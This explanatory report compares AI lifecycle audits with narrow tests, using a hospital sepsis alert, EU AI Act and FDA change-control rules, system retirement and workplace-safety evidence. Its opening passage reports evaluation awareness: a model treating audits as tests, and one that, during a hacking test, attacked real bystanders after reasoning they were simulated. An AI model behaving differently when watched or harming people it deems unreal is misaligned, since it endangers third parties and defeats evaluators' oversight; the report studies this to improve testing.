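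Anthropic reports that in 43 per cent of its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

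Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think the setting is simulated.

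A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety, though a failed test is still informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

The failures so far have three main causes, and tests and audits differ in how well they catch each one. The first Epic model failed largely because its developers had measured the wrong thing. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Wong and colleagues add that the model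 used antibiotics as an input, and these are a strong clue to sepsis but come too late for an early warning.

The Michigan team caught this with a better narrow test, which defined sepsis by clinical criteria and ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened. A lifecycle audit that examined Epic's definition of sepsis and the model's inputs could have caught it before hundreds of hospitals installed the model. But the auditors would have needed medical knowledge to see the flaw. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition of sepsis, so an auditor who only checked the calculation would have approved it.

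The way the AUC is calculated can mislead in a similar way. Wong and colleagues calculated the second version's AUC both for each hospital visit and for each score it produced, every 15 minutes. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the AUC was 0.90 by visit and 0.76 by individual score. The lower figure better reflects the situation of a nurse deciding whether to trust the score on the screen. A test report that gives both figures would solve this problem without an audit.

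### When the setting differs

A test can measure the right thing and still poorly predict how a model will perform at a particular hospital. The University of Michigan had to set the second model's alert threshold at 14 to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

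Working habits also differed between the hospitals. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour without having had a blood count, so the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. At Emory, the share was about 10 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the AUC would not know that the model gave no reliable warning of sepsis in these patients.

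No single test before release could have shown how the model would perform at every hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend a narrow test at each hospital, which could show how the model performs there, but they note that hospitals commonly install sepsis models without one. A lifecycle auditor could find out whether a hospital had run a local test and who had chosen the threshold, but would need such a test to know whether the threshold was right.

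The same problem is harder to solve when a model can tell it is being tested, because it can then behave differently in tests than in use. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but models are also getting better at recognising tests. A lifecycle audit can help by using records of real use, such as logs and incident reports. An audit that relies on the developer's own alignment tests would have the same weakness as those tests.

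### When people behave differently

Staff may ignore or misuse even accurate software, and they have a reason to ignore the second Epic model. Even at the most favourable of the four sites, about three in four of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The study shows how well the model ranked patients, but not how many alerts nurses acted on.

The best evidence on this cause comes from Ren and colleagues. Users or makers had reported problems with how people used 31 of the devices, and makers had recalled 12 of those, or 39 per cent. The recall rate for the other devices was under 4 per cent. The difference is suggestive, but a device can have both a usage problem and a recall without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues say usage problems may arise when people use a device in a different setting from the original one, so the category probably mixes two causes.

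People's reactions to a model can distort measurements of its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and researchers use these orders to decide which patients had sepsis. The alert itself could therefore make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small in their study because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when hospitals switched to the new version.

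A narrow test could catch such failures only if it included staff, for example by having nurses work a simulated shift with a realistic number of false alerts. Lifecycle auditors have a clear advantage because they can look for alerts that nobody answered. But they would still have to measure how many patients got worse care as a result.

### A study that could settle the question

No study has compared audits and tests on the same products, so it is unknown whether audits predict harm better than tests do. Few studies measure harm at all. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) shows in its title how rarely this is done for medical devices. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that there is no single estimate of how often medical AI causes harm relative to how often people use it.

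A better study would follow several hundred medical AI products from before release into use. One team would test each product, and another, working separately, would carry out a lifecycle audit. Each team would file a numerical forecast of how often the product would fail patients. Hospitals would not see the forecasts, which could change how staff used the products, unless a team found a serious danger.

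The hospitals would first run each product silently. Wong and colleagues describe silent testing of both Epic models side by side as the ideal, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts. A new study should therefore begin before hospitals adopt a product. After the silent test, the hospitals would switch the product on in different wards in random order, so that researchers could compare patients in wards using it with patients in wards still waiting for it.

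This design would also separate the three causes of failure. Suppose the maker's own test finds that the hospital alert misses 3 per cent of deteriorating patients. The figure rises to 5 per cent when researchers rescore the same records using a definition that doctors accept, and to 8 per cent in silent use on new wards. Once the alert is live, 14 per cent of deteriorating patients get no timely response to an alert. Measuring the wrong thing would then account for two points of the 11-point gap, the change of setting for three, and people's behaviour for six.

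The study should count harm to patients directly instead of recalls. Recalls are so rare that researchers would need about 280 products in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a difference as large as that between recall rates of 7.8 and 2.6 per cent.

If test scores alone predicted harm almost as well as scores and audit findings together, supporters of narrow tests would be right about this question. The lifecycle view would have the better case if adding the audit findings made the predictions much more accurate.

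For general-purpose models, evaluators could give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test, assigned at random, and compare both sets of results with its behaviour in real use by customers who had agreed to take part. The main obstacle is that the worst behaviour may be very rare. If it occurs once in 100,000 sessions, evaluators would have to examine about 300,000 sessions of real use for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

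## How long does an audit finding stay valid?

An audit finding describes an AI system as it was when the auditors examined it. Suppose the hospital alert passed its second test in March, missing 15 of 500 deteriorating patients. That result will always be true of that version and those patients, but it helps the hospital decide whether to trust the alert in September only if the things that affected the result have stayed much the same.

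Auditors disagree about what to do when the conditions an audit finding depends on change. Some repeat the audit on a schedule, some start a new one after a significant event, and others want software to check continuously.

### How findings expire

A change in the *data* can make a finding outdated even if nobody changes the system. If a nearby hospital closes and sends its elderly patients to these wards, the alert will cover many patients of a kind that was rare in the test. A change to the *model* is a more obvious cause. A retrained model may be more accurate on average and still miss patients whom the old one caught.

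Changes in the *surrounding software* are easier to overlook. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes an invented hospital with four connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery and uses that estimate to set its alert threshold. If the maker of the first system recalibrates it, the second may start missing patients who need an alert, even though its own maker has changed nothing.

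*Users* also change their behavior, for example when nurses who trust the alert take fewer readings. The *purpose* can change as well. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it to decide which employees to promote. The original tests didn't include employees or promotion decisions.

### Scheduled audits

Certification follows a schedule, as do most company audit departments. Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three years.

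The main advantage of auditing on a schedule is that nobody has to notice a problem first, so auditors can find a slow decline that no single event would have revealed. But frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company could release three between one annual audit and the next. Quarterly audits would shorten the gap, but each can take several weeks and takes staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident.

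The audit plan can also go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A department that revised its plan only once a year might have spent the autumn on less urgent audits. Professional guidance recommends reviewing the plan at least quarterly when risks change quickly.

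### Reviews after an event

Auditors can instead start a review after an event such as a new release, a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. Gomez and colleagues describe reviews of this kind that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance.

Reviewing a system after a triggering event puts the effort where something has changed. But someone has to recognise and report the event, and this is often the company that would have to pay for the review and perhaps delay a release. Gradual changes are also easy to miss. If nurses take slightly fewer readings each month, for example, there is never an obvious time to call the auditors.

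### Continuous monitoring

In continuous auditing, software collects logs and other evidence automatically and warns auditors when something crosses a limit. It can reveal a changed safety filter within minutes, and staff don't have to keep answering requests for documents.

It is also the least mature of the three approaches. It takes skills that many audit departments lack, and it gathers a lot of sensitive data that the company then has to protect. Someone also has to audit the monitoring software, a problem that Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential "infinite regress". Software can detect when a manager has not signed a release form, but it is much worse at judging whether a signed release was a sensible decision.

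Some measurements cannot be automated. A computer can count the hospital's alerts instantly, but a doctor has to review records to decide which patients should have had an alert and did not.

### Findings with conditions attached

Brundage and colleagues would use all three approaches, choosing between them by how fast the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger reviews, and automated tools would monitor settings and users' behaviour.

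They also propose that every finding state the conditions it depends on, including the version of the model, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until auditors had reviewed the change. Companies would warn auditors about planned changes, and a public website could show the current status of each company's audits.

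A finding on the hospital alert might then read:

> Version 2.1 misses fewer than 5 per cent of deteriorating patients on adult wards where nurses take readings at least every four hours. This finding lapses if the maker retrains the model, the hospital changes its monitors, or nurses take readings less often.

This is better than an expiry date because the hospital knows what to watch. A certificate valid until December would still look valid in June, even if the maker had replaced the model in April.

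In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. A similar rule for AI would require deciding which changes are material, which is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this, and that AI systems may change far more often, and more subtly, than other regulated products. If every small update cancelled a finding, findings would not last long enough to be useful, but if only large updates did, a company could make many small changes and keep its certificate.

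The conditions also cover only what the auditors thought of. The example includes the clause about readings because the hazard analysis had already identified that danger. A less careful auditor would have left the clause out, and the finding would have stayed officially valid while the alert got worse.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU AI Act has a legal test for when a change is big enough to require a new assessment. For a high-risk system already on the market, it works like this:

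1. *Was the change planned?* If the provider foresaw it in the original conformity assessment, it is not a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, this covers changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.
2. *If it was not planned, what does it affect?* It is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.
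3. *If it is substantial, who is responsible?* Whoever made the change becomes the provider of what the law treats as a new system, and needs a new conformity assessment.

For the new assessment, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites.

CERRE thinks the retailer's change would probably be substantial, because it altered the software's purpose, brought in attendance and performance records, and added a feature that analyses video. Other changes would be harder to classify, such as extending the software to all the retailer's advertised jobs, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. None of these adds a feature, but each could change who gets an interview.

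How long a finding stays valid therefore depends largely on how broadly the provider described its planned changes. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment means fewer new ones later. An auditor should check that the provider actually tested the planned changes, or at least set limits for them. A statement that the provider "may update the model from time to time" is too vague to show what changes to expect.

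CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, as EU authorities have done for medical software. The Commission's guidelines, which were still being prepared in June 2026, will also have to deal with connected systems. In CERRE's hospital example, the update to the surgery tool was part of an approved plan, so it would probably not count as a substantial modification, even though it could make another company's ward alert less safe.

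### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which in effect creates a trigger for review. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) reproduces the Act's definition, which covers incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

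*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shortens the usual 15-day reporting deadline to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This last rule matters because engineers naturally want to fix a dangerous fault at once, which may destroy the evidence.

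The AI Act's reporting duty is narrower for medical devices. If the hospital alert contributed to a patient's death, its maker would report the death under medical device law. The Act's procedure would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination against some patients.

Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that, under the draft guidance, a malfunction could include a misclassification, a significant fall in accuracy or a period when the system is unavailable. The duty to report serious incidents was due to start in August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little effect until the postponed rules on those systems begin. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a parallel duty to report to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*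 notes that the Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

Incident reports are a poor substitute for monitoring, because someone usually has to be harmed first, and someone else has to link the harm to the software. For example, when an alert fails to sound, a doctor may conclude that the patient simply got worse quickly.

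### Approving changes in advance

The US FDA lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes when they apply to sell the device. Normally, a maker needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the change and the tests for it in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, which for the hospital alert might look like this:

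- *The planned changes*: The maker will retrain the model on newer patient records, with the same inputs and for the same adult wards.
- *The method for developing, testing and releasing them*: Each new version must pass a test on at least 500 new deteriorating patients, with a miss rate below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence and no more false alerts than before.
- *An assessment of their impact*: Retraining should help the alert keep up with changes in treatment, but could make it worse for groups that are rare in the new records.

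The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then make each change the plan covers without a new marketing application. If the retrained model fails its test, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker would need a new submission to use the alert on a children's ward, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

This is stricter than certifying a company's procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, because the regulator sees the pass mark before the maker has any results. But the maker runs the tests, and the FDA does not review the results before each update, so the design of the pass mark is crucial. Suppose a plan required only that each version's miss rate be within half a percentage point of the previous version's. Six updates could raise the miss rate from 3 to 6 per cent, and all would pass. A fixed limit of 5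 per cent would prevent this.

The need for new test patients limits how often a model can be updated. Finding 500 takes about six months at one hospital, so a developer that wanted to update the model every three months would need at least two hospitals. Reusing the same patients would be cheaper, but the developer would gradually learn what works for that group.

### The status of FDA guidance

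The FDA first finalised its guidance on change control plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. A 2022 law gives the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, but the guidance is not binding. Other countries may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has also finalised a document on these plans. That document, IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, came out in August 2026.

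The FDA's wider guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

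### Which tests an update reopens

If the maker of the hospital alert retrained the model on newer records and changed nothing else, the team would go back to the original test plan and decide which findings depended on the old model.

| Earlier finding | Status after retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The alert misses fewer than 5 per cent of patients | Test again on new patients | The new model gives different outputs |
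| False alerts stay within the limit | Test again | The same change could produce more of them |
| The alert works for patients with darker skin | Test again, with enough of these patients | A better average could hide a worse result for this group |
| The low-oxygen rule and lost-data alarm work | Quick check | The code is the same, but engineers may have packaged it wrongly |
| Nurses respond to alerts in time | Test again if the number or timing of alerts changes | More alerts could make nurses slower |
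| Staff can go back to the paper chart | Still valid until the next scheduled drill | This does not depend on the model |

The entry for nurses is the easiest to get wrong. If the new model sends 60 alerts a day instead of 40, the old finding about response times may no longer hold, even though alerts still reach the ward in the same way. An engineer who looked only at the software could miss this.

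### Deciding to retire a system

Eventually the owner will stop updating the system and switch it off. An auditor can treat this as one more stage, with its own decision, tests and records.

The decision to stop using an AI system may have several causes. Under the AI Act, a provider that believes its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct it, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. A deployer that sees a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A system may also fail its risk criterion, lose its supplier's support or perform worse than a newer product. An auditor would check that the owner decided in advance when to stop using the system and named someone with the authority to do so.

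The owner then needs a replacement, even if it is manual. If the hospital plans to go back to its paper chart, the auditor should ask nurses to use the chart for a shift, because new staff may never have seen one. Other software may depend on the retired system. In CERRE's hospital, the program that allocates beds uses the ward alert's predictions, so switching off the alert without warning could disrupt admissions.

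Staff should then cancel the passwords and digital keys that connected the system to other services, and an auditor can test this by trying to use them. Deletion of the data and the model is harder to confirm, since copies may remain in backups, on users' devices or with suppliers.

### Retirements on record

Companies treat these parts differently. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would switch off the system that recognised people in users' photographs. It promised to delete more than a billion face templates, but kept the model that produced them. Earlier that year, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete both certain users' data and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

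Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the parameters of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This would let investigators run an old model again, but Anthropic also has to protect the parameters from theft for longer.

Users may suffer if a company retires a model too quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI could have anticipated the problem by surveying how people used the old model.

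These cases mostly show what companies decided or promised. An auditor would also want the deletion logs and a list of who still held copies.

### How long to keep the records

The AI Act requires the maker to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use, not after it retires. An employer that used the CV software for 12 years could find that the maker no longer had to keep the file. The minimum for logs is only six months. An applicant who complained after eight months might learn that the company had lawfully deleted the record of the decision, unless another law required the company to keep it longer.

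EU privacy law restricts how long organisations may hold personal data, so the owner cannot keep every record forever. The owner has to decide which records would be most useful if something went wrong, and set a date for deleting the rest.

### What investigators need

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, offer a guide to that choice. Their Forensic AI Life Cycle is for people who investigate crimes involving AI, and it sorts the process into seven stages according to the evidence each one leaves:

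- *governance and quality assurance*: policies, risk assessments, audit and test results, version histories;
- *data acquisition*: the raw data, purchase records, access logs;
- *data preparation*: the processed data and the software that changed it;
- *model development*: the model, earlier saved copies, training settings;
- *model integration*: the code around the model, such as input checks and output filters;
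- *deployment*: the packaged software, hosting contracts, keys for connected services;
- *use*: inputs, outputs, logs, and traces of any tools the system used.

The stages have no fixed order, because teams often repeat or skip them. An investigator should look for evidence from all seven stages, whichever one the suspected crime belongs to.

The researchers then asked which questions investigators could answer with this evidence. Established methods can usually show who was responsible, when a system first behaved abnormally, whether someone swapped the model during deployment and what actions the system took. No reliable method yet exists for inferring developers' intentions from a model or for proving which input caused a particular action. Staeves and colleagues therefore recommend starting with ordinary documents and often treating the model as a last resort.

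They tested the scheme on one case, the US government's investigation of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. All 30 AI-related items they found in the public file fitted into the scheme, 26 of them under governance and quality assurance. These included policies on drivers' phones and fatigue, and two audits done after the crash. One case can't show that the scheme is complete, and the mix of items partly reflects what these investigators chose to ask for. But a company that kept the car's software and discarded its staff policies would have destroyed much of the evidence in this file.

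For the hospital alert, the most useful things to keep would be the risk file, the version history, the logs and a working copy of each released model. An investigator could then feed a patient's readings into the right version and see whether it should have raised an alert. The model would be of little help without the readings, so the hospital and the maker need to agree on how long each keeps its part.

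### How well the frameworks cover retirement

FALC has no stage for retirement. Staeves and colleagues acknowledge that retirement produces evidence, such as deletion logs, records of when backups expired and certificates of destruction. They left retirement out because its main questions are whether the data was really deleted and whether copies remain, and they consider those a separate subject.

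Other frameworks vary widely. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, groups retirement with system changes and third-party review in the last of the five stages in its guide *Governing AI Across its Lifecycle*.

| Framework | Coverage of retirement |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | A full stage, with decisions on what to delete, keep and reuse, and an audit trail for safety-related systems |
| Australian government guidance | A separate stage for the entire production system |
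| NIST framework | A few of its 72 outcomes, including safe phase-out and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| ISACA | Part of one stage |
| Draft standard prEN 18228 | Part of the period in which the provider collects and reviews information |
| EU AI Act | Rules on withdrawal, recall and keeping records, but no procedure for a planned retirement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None of its 38 controls specifically concerns retirement |
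| SMACTR, Kim and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues | No stage for it |
| Staeves and colleagues | Left for future research |

The frameworks written specifically for auditors help least in judging how long a finding stays valid. An auditor could use ISO/IEC 5338 to identify the decisions the owner should carry out, then check for the records that Staeves and colleagues name as evidence that the owner did so.

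### Which approach finds problems soonest

Gomez and colleagues' ratings of different schedules are judgements, and a fair comparison would need faults with known starting dates. Simple arithmetic shows why the answer probably depends on the fault.

About 1,000 patients deteriorate at the hospital each year, or 83 a month. Suppose the alert's miss rate rises from 3 to 8 per cent on a random date. A yearly audit would come about six months later on average, by which time the alert would have missed about 25 extra patients. Suppose instead that doctors check the records every month, and the hospital investigates whenever they find seven or more misses. The hospital would have about a 50 per cent chance of noticing the rise each month. On average, it would notice after two months and about eight extra misses, and false alarms would occur about once in seven years.

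A review triggered by an event could do better or much worse. If a new version of the model caused the rise, a test before release could prevent every extra miss. But if nurses had started taking fewer readings, there might be no event to trigger a review.

Researchers could study this with copies of real systems that run in the background alongside the live ones. They would introduce faults on random dates, such as a loosened filter, an unrecorded change of model or a gradual shift in the data. Separate teams would look for the faults through yearly audits, event-triggered reviews or continuous monitoring. The researchers would record how long each team took to find each fault, how much harm it would have done by then, and how many false alarms and hours of work each approach produced. The people who set up the monitoring should not know which faults to expect, because they could design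 it to catch those faults and the study would then overstate how well monitoring works.

Real incidents could supplement the experiment, because investigators can often work out when a fault began from version histories and old test results. But incident records leave out faults that nobody found, so they can't show which approach misses the most faults.

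## Do audited processes make systems safer, and at what cost?

No controlled study has shown that lifecycle audits of AI systems reduce harm. Researchers have piloted audit procedures on real systems, as Kim and colleagues did at two organisations, but nobody has published a comparison of how many people were harmed by audited AI products and by similar unaudited ones. Supporters therefore rely partly on evidence from older fields. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where inspectors and certifiers have examined organisations for decades and insurers have counted the injuries.

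### Tools without evidence

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for developing and governing AI responsibly, such as questionnaires, code and detailed guides. Only 36.3 per cent mentioned any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tool was easy to use or had the claimed effect. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence, so SMACTR's invented photo booth would qualify.

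The figure combines ease of use with effectiveness, so probably a much smaller share of tools have evidence that they prevent harm. However, the reviewers looked at what creators reported when they introduced their tools, so they could have missed later trials by other people. Very few of the tested tools covered the whole lifecycle and involved users and affected communities. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that companies may misuse untested tools and gain a false sense of assurance.

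### Inspections chosen by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, which makes the effect of their visits hard to measure. These workplaces have more injuries than others, but not because of the inspections. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

Researchers could avoid this problem in California because the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 firms the agency picked between 1996 and 2006 with 409 others from the same industries and regions. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury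 claims by 26 per cent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period they studied.

The researchers took their figures from insurance claims because firms' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. After the federal regulator fined a few large factories for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. An AI audit could have the same effect, since a company that starts to log failures properly will look less safe than before.

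Levine compares the study to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor reviewed it and rated the causal evidence only as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew the names, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves, and the groups could have differed in ways nobody measured. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large unmeasured difference less likely.

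The same researchers later studied a bigger lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to decide which workplaces to inspect among some of the country's most dangerous. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* gives the results for 13,251 workplaces. Those OSHA chose had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years. OSHA never inspected a fifth of the chosen workplaces, and among those it did inspect, the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time.

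*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the same programme, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9 per cent, over five years. The longer follow-up probably explains part of the difference. The 3 per cent estimate may also be too low, because OSHA inspected 24 per cent of the unchosen workplaces anyway within three years. But the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis behind the 3 per cent estimate, which makes it less likely that they chose a method because it gave a good result.

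Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a different method and also found that inspections reduced the more serious kinds of injury. OSHA targeted workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cut-off, so Li and Singleton used the jump in inspections at that cut-off to estimate the effect.

### Inspections with and without fines

Workplace inspections seem to reduce injuries mainly when they result in penalties. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) summarises a review of research from 1990 to 2013. The reviewers found strong evidence that inspections with citations or fines reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without them have no effect. They found no evidence that advisory visits help. A firm's first inspection also improved compliance much more than later ones did.

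A 2013 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses health research, was more cautious. According to Public Health Law Research, the review found that enforcement reduced injuries in the long term but not the short term, and rated the evidence as low or very low quality.

### Do certificates make firms safer?

Certification is harder to study than inspection because firms choose whether to seek it. Accredia and INAIL's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) reports a 22.6 per cent lower accident rate at Italian companies certified to ISO 45001. Accredia accredits Italy's certifiers, so it has an interest in this result. Safer firms may also be more likely to seek certification, so the gap could exist even if certification had no effect.

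Levine uses a US scheme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates to explain how a safety programme can appear to work when it has no effect. Suppose 100 average firms adopt such a programme. Two years later, some have fewer injuries than before and some have more, purely by chance. Only those with fewer injuries can join the scheme, so all its members will appear to have improved.

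*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) examined when the gap appeared by comparing 805 Danish workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a forerunner of ISO 45001, with 12,297 similar workplaces that had no certificate. The risk of a severe accident at the certified workplaces was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years afterwards. Either safer workplaces sought certificates, or workplaces became safer while they prepared for the audit. The second explanation would support auditing, because it would mean that firms fix faults when they expect an audit.

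*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) also found that safer US workplaces were more likely to seek OHSAS 18001 certification. But it compared changes over time at certified and similar uncertified workplaces, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent.

Canadian studies of a similar design found benefits in some industries and not in others. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) studied 14,377 certified firms in Alberta. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 14 per cent relative to similar uncertified firms. Disabling injuries, a wider category that includes people moved to lighter duties, fell by only 3 per cent. Some certified firms may have become better at finding light work for injured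 employees rather than at preventing injuries.

Macpherson et al. found a 28 per cent relative fall in lost-time injuries at certified firms in Ontario, but no effect outside construction and no fall in injuries that caused no lost working time. A newer Ontario scheme rewards firms with a rebate on their insurance. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) found no significant overall effect among 1,680 firms, but lost-time injuries were 9 to 11 per cent lower than otherwise expected when COVID-19 claims were excluded.

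Dangerous firms may also seek certificates because they have more need to show that they are safe. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) examined survey data on 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms, but they had more deaths. The survey covered a single period, so it could not show whether any firm had improved.

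Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, compared 652 pairs of South Korean factories. Certified factories scored higher than uncertified ones on management's commitment to safety and on workers' participation, but the numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. Certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries each and uncertified ones averaged 0.33, so the study may have been too small to detect a useful effect.

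ISO 9001 is a general standard for quality, not safety. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that injury rates fell slightly at those that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not.

The studies that follow firms over time therefore suggest that certification may prevent no injuries, about a fifth of them, or occasionally more. This uncertainty matters less to a buyer who only wants a safer supplier, because certified workplaces in the Danish and US data were safer on average, whether or not certification was the cause. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know the cause, because a compulsory certificate would no longer single out the firms that chose to seek one.

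### How far the results carry over to AI

| Evidence from workplaces | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections, backed by fines | Checks by market surveillance authorities under the AI Act | Safety inspectors enforce detailed rules on known hazards, while AI has few agreed limits |
| Advisory visits | Internal or voluntary audits, such as SMACTR | The visits in these studies may have been too brief to help |
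| OHSAS 18001 and ISO 45001 certificates | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Firms bear some of the cost when their workers get hurt, but AI often harms outsiders |
| ISO 9001 certificates | Quality management under EN 18286 | EN 18286 aims at safety and fundamental rights as well as orderly production |

The inspection results are the strongest, but they apply to a kind of AI audit that hardly exists yet. Authorities will not enforce the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Most current AI audits are voluntary and carry no fines, so they resemble the advisory visits for which reviewers found no benefit.

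AI audits could be more useful than factory inspections for two reasons. A repair to one AI product can reach every customer at once, whereas a guard fitted to a machine after an inspection protects only the people in that factory. AI developers have also had few inspections of any kind, and first inspections tend to achieve the most.

A company that sells CV-sorting software usually has less financial reason to act on an audit than an employer has to act on a safety inspector's advice. An employer's insurance costs can rise when its workers are injured, but the software company usually pays nothing when its product wrongly rejects an applicant. Without fines or publicity, it could ignore an auditor's findings and lose little money.

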